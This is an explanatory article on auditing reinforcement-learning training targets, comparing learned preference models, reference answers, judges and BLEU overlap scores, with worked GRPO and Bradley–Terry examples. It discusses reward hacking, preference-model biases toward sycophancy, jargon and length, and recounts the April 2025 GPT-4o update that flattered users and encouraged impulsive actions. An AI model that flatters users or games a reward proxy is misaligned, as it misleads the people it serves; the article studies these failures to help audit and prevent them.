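# Reference Examples as Auditable Training Targets in Place of Learned Preference Models

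## What a reward is and what it means to audit one

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

For open-ended questions, the reward usually comes from a preference model, a neural network that scores answers. It learns to do this from choices that people or another AI made between pairs of answers. Its standards are stored in the network's weights, so nobody can read them directly. Developers can instead score answers against a text that people can read, such as a reference (an example answer to the prompt, written by a person or another model) or a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). The argument for doing so is largely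 about oversight, since someone outside the company can read the text and see what the training pushes the model toward. How much they can learn this way depends on what a reward does to a model during training.

### The training loop

Imagine a medicine and the prompt "How much of it should an adult take?", with the reference "The dose is 5 mg twice a day". In one round of training the policy writes several answers to this prompt. It builds each answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ. The scoring procedure gives every answer a reward. The algorithm then shifts the policy's weights a little and the loop starts again with other prompts, often for thousands or millions of batches, according to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods. In simplified form, the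 core of the update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the weights to make that answer more probable. The advantage $A$ scales this move, so the answer becomes more probable when $A$ is positive and less probable when it is negative.

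Algorithms differ mainly in how they get from rewards to advantages. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

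$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the policy writes four answers about the medicine, and their rewards have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 5 mg twice a day." | 0.85 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
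| "5 mg, morning and evening, with food." | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| "10 mg a day." | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| "50 mg twice a day." | 0.15 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

(These figures divide the squared deviations by four. Some software divides by three, which shrinks the advantages to about 1.21 and 0.17; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

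The advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group. Adding 0.1 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Four dangerous answers with rewards of 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 and 0 would also get advantages of +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, so the update would favour the least bad of them as strongly as it favours a correct answer in the table. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

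This makes a reward harder to audit. A criterion that every answer in the group meets, or that every answer fails, has no effect on the update, however prominent it is in the written criteria. If none of the four answers mentions kidney disease, a criterion about kidney disease changes nothing. Small differences in reward can also produce large updates. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 give advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as large as those that separated the right dose from a tenfold overdose. Once the policy gets the dose right every time, a minor feature that earns an extra 0.02 can determine the direction of training.

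The division by the standard deviation causes this, and Lambert recounts that some researchers propose removing it. Removing it would shrink the advantage of a rare correct answer to a hard prompt, which is often just what a developer wants the policy to learn from. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question. If exactly one of the 64 is right, the division gives that answer an advantage of about 7.9, while subtracting the mean alone would give about 0.98.

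GRPO also assigns credit coarsely. When the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, all tokens in the answer share one advantage, so in the second answer above "with food" gets as much credit as "5 mg". The original formula also averages over the tokens of each answer, so a long bad answer is penalized less per token than a short bad one. *OR Else* cites a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, whose inventors traced a drift toward longer answers to the optimization itself. A policy can therefore become wordy even when no reward depends on length.

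Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the policy's probabilities drift from those of a frozen earlier copy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Lambert reports that DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.04 and that many recent runs to train reasoning models omit it. Researchers call the frozen copy the "reference model", but it has nothing to do with reference answers.

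Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually comes before reinforcement learning, trains the policy to reproduce example answers token by token. SFT on the medicine prompt would push the policy toward the exact words "The dose is 5 mg twice a day". In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers and the reference is used only for comparison, so "5 mg every twelve hours" can get the same reward.

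### Where scores come from

Some rewards need no model. In mathematics, a short program can extract the final number from an answer and compare it with the known one. In Lambert's example, the problem is to sum the primes below 20, and an answer of 77 earns 1 while anything else earns 0. For code, a program runs the function the policy wrote on inputs with known outputs, and some set-ups give partial credit when only some tests pass. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward for mathematics as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise.

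Equivalence is easy to check for numbers but hard to check for prose. A rule that requires "5 mg" and "twice" would reject "one 5 mg tablet every twelve hours" and accept "never take 5 mg twice a day". The answer to a request such as explaining opportunity cost, which Lambert discusses alongside the primes example, has no final number to extract, so a scorer has to weigh its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness.

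So developers use a model as the scorer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes networks that output only a number from generative ones that write out their verdict. A judge, which some papers call a verifier, is a language model that scores answers during training, with or without a reference or rubric in its prompt. Its instructions are in ordinary prose that anyone can read. One well-known judge prompt, which Lambert reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the length of the answers. Finding out how much depth the judge will trade for accuracy, or whether it really ignores length, takes testing. Judges also tend to do worse than purpose-built preference models on tests of scoring accuracy, Lambert notes, so a developer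 who switches to a judge for its readable instructions may lose accuracy.

Each of these scores is a proxy for something else the developer cares about. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving, or while worsening, what it was meant to measure. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses the economic term "rent" for the part of the proxy reward that the true reward does not support. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward gets better at earning it on new prompts too. For example, if answers that open with "As any doctor will confirm" gain 0.05 each time, the policy will learn to use the phrase, even though it tells patients nothing more about their medicine.

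### The three parts of a training target

The training target is everything that determines which answers score highly. It has up to three parts: data that people can read, a rule that turns the data into a score, and a model that applies the rule.

| Kind of reward | Readable data | Scoring rule | Model that applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-checked | Known answers or tests | Equivalence, or tests passed | None |
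| Preference model | Pairs of answers, with the choice between them | The network's output is the score | The preference model |
| Word overlap (BLEU, for example) | References | A counting formula | None |
| Judge with a reference | References and the judge's instructions | The scale the instructions set | The judge |
| Rubric | Criteria and their weights | Weighted total of criteria met | Usually a judge |

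*DeepSeekMath* divides any training method into data source, reward function and algorithm, and *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) divides any machine-learning task into data, model and optimization problem. Both place the whole scorer within a single component. An audit is worth conducting at a finer level, because some parts of the scorer may be legible and others not.

Preference pairs are used only to train the reward network, which then produces scores without them, so an auditor could read every pair and still not know what score a given answer would get. A reference is used each time an answer is scored, but the target also depends on how the two are compared, so the same reference can give different targets. Suppose the reference is "The dose is 5 mg twice a day" and the policy answers "5 mg every twelve hours". A formula that counts shared words gives a middling score. A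 judge instructed to check whether the dose matches gives full marks. If the judge is instead asked whether the answer is more helpful than the reference, the result depends on what the judge treats as helpful, and a longer answer with a warning about alcohol might win.

A training target can also change during a run. In the iterative version of GRPO, DeepSeek kept training the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixing in 10% of older data, and then continued training the policy with the updated reward model. An auditor who inspected only the first reward model would not have seen the one that set the rewards by the end.

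### Auditing the target and auditing the model

An audit here is an inspection of the training target, by someone inside or outside the developer, to learn what the policy is being trained toward. This differs from testing the finished model. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), for example, works backwards from a model's behaviour to infer what objective the model might be pursuing. Several objectives usually fit the same behaviour, so the method returns a range of candidates with a measure of uncertainty, and it flags prompts on which the inferred objective should not be trusted. An auditor who has a written target knows what the developer rewarded, but still needs behavioural tests to find out what the policy learned from it.

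The idea of documenting a training target predates the current generation of models. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a living document that records what a system optimizes for, the assumptions behind that choice and later changes to it. They argued that the usual documentation, such as a model card, describes a model without recording why its designers chose a learning method or what evidence would make them reconsider. One of their examples is route planning, where the same traffic model sends drivers different ways depending on whether the system minimizes travel time or fuel use.

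The law has moved some way in this direction. Point 2(b) of *Annex XI* (2024) to the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document "what the model is designed to optimise for". The duties apply from 2 August 2025, and providers must give the documentation to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This gives a regulator a description, which falls well short of giving outsiders the files they would need to recompute a score. In the United States, six large AI companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, under a timetable reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

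### Five questions for an audit

The five questions below are meant for comparing kinds of reward and are not taken from any statute or published standard. A reward can do well on one question and badly on another.

1. Can a person read what scores highly? For the medicine prompt the answer is yes, in seconds. Scale makes it harder. DeepSeek trained on about 144,000 questions, and at a minute each an auditor would need 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. In practice people will read a sample, so what counts is whether a sample is representative of the rest.

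2. Can an outsider recompute a score? With a counting formula and the reference, anyone with a laptop can. With a judge, the outsider also needs the exact version of the model, its full instructions and its sampling settings, since a judge that picks tokens at random may score the same answer differently on a second try. Under GRPO even a correct score is not enough to recover the push on the policy. That requires the rewards of the other answers in the group, which the developer has to have logged.

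3. Can a score be traced to features of the answer? The second answer in the table above earned 0.55 and the first 0.85, though both give the right dose. The gap could come from "with food", from the missing verb or from "morning and evening" in place of "twice a day". An auditor can find out by changing one feature at a time and scoring the answer again, provided that the scorer is available. A judge's written explanation is a lead to follow up, and it need not match what moved the score.

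4. Can the trained model's behaviour be predicted? The fair test is to write predictions down before seeing the model and then compare. Knowing the target is only part of what a forecaster needs, because the starting model and the algorithm matter too. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate city streets using absolute directions such as north and east, and then faced a test with left and right. Accuracy per step began at 80.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, and SFT on the same task cut it to 1.3%. Nobody could have told those two outcomes apart from the task alone.

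5. Can omissions be noticed? "The dose is 5 mg twice a day" is silent about the daily maximum, about kidney disease and about what to do after a missed dose. An answer that leaves these out can still earn a perfect score, and nothing in the training records will look wrong. A pharmacist who reads the reference might spot the gap at once, but only by bringing knowledge that the reference does not contain.

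## How learned preference models work and what can be seen inside them

Suppose someone reads two answers to the medicine prompt, "Take 5 mg twice a day" (A) and "5 mg, morning and evening, with food" (B), and picks B. A developer training a preference model collects tens or hundreds of thousands of such choices. Anyone who has the dataset can read this part of the training target, but the function that the network learns from the choices is unreadable.

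### From choices to a score

The network usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. They then need a way to relate two scores to one choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things by paired comparison. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, set out the standard form. The probability that the winning answer $y^+$ beats the losing answer $y^-$ is

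$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Training minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$, summed over all the pairs. Suppose that the network starts out giving A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.2. B won, so $m$ is −0.3. The network gives the actual outcome a probability of only 0.43, and the update raises B's score and lowers A's. The size of this push is $1-\sigma(m)$, so it shrinks as the network gets the pair right:

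| B's score minus A's | Probability that B wins | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

As with GRPO's advantages, only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of 3.1 is neither good nor bad by itself. The difference also reflects how far people agree rather than how much the answers differ in quality. If 70% of people choose B, the loss is lowest when B scores 0.85 higher. If everyone chooses B, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, even if they all think B is only slightly better. A unanimous choice about a trivial matter can therefore produce a larger difference in scores than a split choice about a dangerous error.

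Each label records which answer won but not why. The person may have picked B for the advice about food, for the clearer timing, or because it seemed friendlier. As Oprea and Bâra point out, a judgement with many dimensions reaches the network as a single comparison. The network can only infer the reason from what winning answers have in common across the dataset. Any feature more common in winners than in losers helps lower the loss, whether or not people cared about it.

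### Summaries of the preference data

Such features are hard to find by reading pairs one at a time, because they show up only across many pairs. Researchers have therefore built tools that summarize a whole dataset in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early tool that derives written principles that might explain the choices and uses AI annotators to test them.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, convert the two answers in each pair into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and subtract one from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses such a list as a few active features, on these differences. It learns 32 features, each a recurring kind of difference, and about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a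 short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the results don't track the feature. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

They ran this on seven datasets. Some of the effects in four of them are:

| Source of the choices | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
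|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site where users vote between models | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, choices by crowdworkers for the developer Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
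| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Developers often mix such datasets, and a mixture of LMArena and HH-RLHF would push a model both toward and away from refusing harmful requests. Nobody would notice this from the preference model's overall accuracy. Developers can also use the summary to fix the data. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a preference model on the result. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and accuracy on other subjects barely changed.

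The sustainability result shows that a summary can mislead. When the researchers read the underlying pairs, they found that the losing answers had mostly brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant to the question. The result could be mistaken for hostility to environmentalism, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A preference model could still learn to penalize the topic everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

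These summaries are also incomplete. Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The readable features averaged 0.672, and a preference model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. Averaged across the datasets, the features recovered 67% of the preference model's improvement over guessing, leaving about a third undescribed. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The effects are correlations, so a feature may predict preferences only because it tends to appear alongside something people want. That distinction matters less for training, because a network can learn the feature either way.

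*Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds similar style preferences with a different tool. It scores traits on a scale where positive numbers mean that annotators' choices encourage the trait. Verbosity scores 0.34 in the MultiPref dataset, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in data from a public voting arena. Politeness scores about 0.15 in the first two and close to zero in the arena.

Some labels may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites an annotator in PRISM who saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" followed by an ordinary greeting, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. An auditor who read all three ratings would still not know what the annotator wanted.

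### Editing answers to see what moves the score

Once the preference model exists, an auditor can also edit answers and rescore them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting ("structure"), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate it. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, such as smoother prose, they had the exaggerated version rewritten again without the feature and compared the two rewrites. Three people also judged each pair.

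Skew is how often the preference model gives the exaggerated version the higher score, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from that of most human judges. Skew alone doesn't show that a model is wrong, because people may like lists too. The four preference models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, but their miscalibration on those pairs was only about 15%. Miscalibration was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% across all five features.

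All four preference models were trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, so the researchers could look for the cause there. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a network whose only input was whether each answer used a list would give lists a bonus of $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64. The same calculation for jargon gives a bonus of about 0.18.

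A bonus of 0.18 is small, but it would decide every comparison in which nothing else differed. The edited pairs are built to keep everything else the same, so a slight tilt in the training data can produce a strong bias in the test. The exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preference models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the same pairs. People were less favourable to jargon in the edited pairs than in the training data, probably because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real expertise. These results are good evidence that the data contributed to the bias, though the researchers didn't retrain the models on balanced data to measure how much.

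Better preference models are still biased. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality models and found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. It also found two less familiar biases, one toward the style of particular language models and one involving the order in which answers appear.

All these tests require someone to think of the feature first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose explanations. The language model reads a prompt, two answers and which answer scored higher, then writes short statements of what the preference model may be rewarding.

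A statement is faithful if the behaviour it describes affects the preference model's score. To test this, an editing model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as it can. The same preference model then scores both answers again, and the statement passes if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls. He and colleagues also used this test in training, rewarding the explainer for statements that passed.

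One test prompt is "Why can cattle fly?", and one proposed explanation for the stronger answer's higher score is that it responds directly before giving context. When the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer, its score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. Removing the direct response from the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.062 to 5.750. The explanation passes the test, but the weaker answer had been muddled about whether cattle have wings, so the added sentence also made it more correct. The test therefore doesn't show whether the preference model rewarded directness or correctness.

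Another example shows why this kind of inspection is useful. The prompt is to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, for which $v = -1$. One answer works through the steps and arrives at 24, and the other just gives 4. Both are wrong, but the preference model scored the first at 4.812 and the second at 2.391. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first answer lowered its score by 3.586 points, more than the gap between the two.

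On 300 new pairs for each of three preference models, between 38% and 48% of the tool's explanations passed in both directions. Explanations from GPT-4o, an older general model with no special training for the task, passed 35% to 38% of the time. Any score change in the right direction counts, however small, so edits that shifted scores at random would pass about a quarter of the time. The tool therefore does better than chance but fails more often than it succeeds. It is reasonable to use it to suggest possible flaws in a preference model, but it is a poor way to certify that the model is sound.

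Developers can use these findings to repair preference models, with mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature is marked as worse. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose for structure and sycophancy. In a study by He and colleagues, similar pairs raised one model's score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations account for only a small part of the gain. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts only the network's final scoring layer instead of retraining the whole network, although Fein and colleagues found that some biases are hard to remove with simple linear corrections of this sort.

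### What the starting model contributes

Some of a preference model's standards don't come from the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading public preference models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score a list of single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had already sorted these words into "agency" words, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

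Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. Over 54 versions of the question, the effect size was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers class as medium. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

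Public preference models differ in many ways besides their starting point, so the researchers also trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on the same pairs, with the same settings and the same Bradley–Terry loss. On the 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Because both models learned from identical text, an auditor could not have explained the difference by reading the pairs.

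In runs on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. That may not be enough for other models. A preference model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs. Two public models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

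The researchers traced the leanings back to the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assign to the same words, before any preference training. A one-word answer is a narrow test, and these are measurements of scores, so how much of the difference would reach a policy trained on them is a further question. But an auditor can't treat the starting model as a neutral container for the data. Its name belongs in the description of the training target, and so do the results of tests on the finished scorer. (Preference labels can also carry traits that no reader would see in them, a problem that references share.)

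### The sycophancy update of April 2025

Most of this evidence comes from public models, but one well-documented case comes from a commercial product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

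OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight, and the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and others had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

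Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70, while the user-feedback signal scores them 0.50 and 0.90. If user feedback has a weight of 10%, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.72. At 25%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.725. Neither signal has changed, so an audit of each one separately would give the same results in both cases.

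OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong. The trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal used in training, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well in it.

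OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy at the time. This readable statement of the goal didn't prevent the failure, because training rewarded a weighted sum that nobody had tested for sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how far each answer agreed with the user in three public datasets. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena) and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the effect came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, so the results do not show that people simply reward flattery.

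The averages hide some bad results, though. Where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the figure was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Even when people in a dataset agree with users for good reasons, a network trained on it may learn that agreement itself earns reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing the pairs by whether the user's claim is valid and reweighting them before training. OpenAI has not published its thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether such an audit would have caught the April update.

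### What these tools can tell an auditor, and when

Developers can summarize the choices in preference data before training on them, when problems are easiest to fix. A summary reveals the bias against refusals in LMArena, but not the influence of the starting model or any exaggeration of a slight tilt in the data. Finding those requires a trained preference model but not a trained policy, so a developer that tests its preference model first can still act before the reward affects the policy.

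Recomputing a preference model's score is easier than these models' reputation suggests. A model with fixed weights gives essentially the same number for the same text every time, which a judge may not. But an outside auditor needs the weights, or at least permission to submit answers for scoring. Christian and colleagues could do their work because the models they studied were public. For a commercial model like GPT-4o, an auditor would also need to know how its developer weighted the different reward signals.

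Researchers can only partly trace a preference model's score to features of an answer. Editing the answer shows clearly how a feature affects the score, provided that someone has already thought of that feature and the edit changes nothing else. Automatic explanations can also identify features nobody has listed, but they are wrong more than half the time.

None of the tools predicts the trained policy's behaviour by itself. If a tool shows, for example, that the preference model rewards jargon, an auditor can reasonably expect the policy to use more of it. The size of the increase is harder to predict, because a heavily optimized policy writes answers unlike any in the original pairs, and the preference model's scores are least reliable on such answers.

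The method of Movva and colleagues can also help find omissions in preference data. Its descriptions of how answers differ don't depend on the labels, so a developer can produce them before paying anyone to choose. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, which drew its answers from 21 models, the answers to a question about abortion or religion differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question at all. In Community Alignment, where one model had to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the answers differ in what they recommend. If both answers in every pair take the same position on an issue, the developer can't learn from the choices which position people prefer, however many more choices they collect.

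## Scoring answers by their overlap with a reference text

Instead of using a preference model, a developer can score an answer by counting how many of its words and phrases also occur in a reference text. The training target is then a text and a formula, so an auditor can see exactly which words contributed to the score. But two sentences can share most of their words and mean opposite things, so even a fully readable target can favour a wrong answer.

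### How BLEU works

The best-known overlap score is BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which Kishore Papineni and colleagues published in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, for n from one to four. For each n, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

Clipping counts each n-gram in an answer at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. For the reference "The dose is 5 mg twice a day", it lowers the one-word precision of the answer "day day day day" from 4/4 to 1/4.

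BLEU combines the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Precision alone would favour fragments, since every n-gram in "5 mg twice a" matches, so a brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of any answer shorter than the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

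Here $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference. Against the same eight-word reference, five answers score as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is 5 mg twice a day | Yes | 8/8 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 5/5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The dose is not 5 mg twice a day | No | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Take 5 mg twice a day | Yes | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
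| The dose is 50 mg twice a day | No | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Take 5 mg every morning and every evening | Yes | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 1 | 0 |

The answer with the tenfold overdose scores 0.50. The correct paraphrase in the last row scores 0, because it shares no three-word phrase with the reference and one zero factor makes the product zero. If a policy generated the last four answers as a GRPO group, the overdose answer would get an advantage of about +0.4 and the correct paraphrase about −1.7, so training would make the overdose answer more likely.

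Software often avoids zeros by smoothing. One common method adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction. This gives the paraphrase 0.21 and the overdose 0.60, so their order stays the same.

A second reference helps more. With several references, an n-gram counts if it occurs in any of them, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the answer. Adding "Take 5 mg every morning and every night" as a second reference raises the unsmoothed score of the paraphrase from 0 to 0.84 and leaves the score of the overdose answer at 0.50.

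Most answers from an assistant are much longer than these. A long correct answer usually shares some phrases with the reference, so it rarely scores zero, but a single error also lowers the score less. Changing one word removes at most ten n-gram matches, so a copy of a 200-word reference with only the dose changed would score about 0.99.

### Translation systems trained on overlap

Translation researchers trained models on such scores long before anyone applied them to chatbots. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes one large attempt. BLEU suits whole test sets better than single sentences, so Google's researchers used a variant they called GLEU as the reward. GLEU pools all the n-grams, divides the number of matches by the number of n-grams in the output and by the number in the reference, and takes the smaller result. The overdose sentence would score 16/26, or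 0.62.

For English to French, this training raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters fluent in both languages scored 500 examples on a scale from 0 to 6, and their average was 4.46 before the training and 4.44 after. The researchers noted that the sample and the BLEU gain were both small, but they doubted the benefit enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

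Later researchers disagreed about what the training did. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argued that a translation model mostly samples words it already gives a high probability, so training has little else to reinforce. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) presented evidence that training could also move low-ranked words up, and confirmed that the choice of reward matters.

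*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) compared BLEU with BLEURT, a learned metric. Training on BLEURT lowered the BLEU score for German-to-English translation from 30.21 to 28.94, but human judges found that the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the original meaning. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a model to answer spoken questions, using several overlap scores as rewards, one at a time. Each reward gave the best result on its own metric, usually with worse results on the others, and BLEU gave the best average.

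### BLEU and people's choices

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, applied the idea to general-purpose assistants. They first checked how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was also the one a person preferred. They sampled about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties, and had other language models write references for the prompts.

| Scorer | Agreement with people |
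|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Preference model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Preference model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% (75.6% elsewhere in the paper) |

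The paper gives two figures for the larger preference model, 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its detailed analysis. BLEU with five references trails the first by 1.4 points and the second by 3.4. The second figure is more plausible, since the first would put the larger model behind the smaller one, which ranked lower on a standard test of preference models.

Either way, BLEU agrees with human choices almost as often as large networks trained on them do. Part of that agreement is possible without a reference, though, because always picking the longer answer matches human choices 65.1% of the time.

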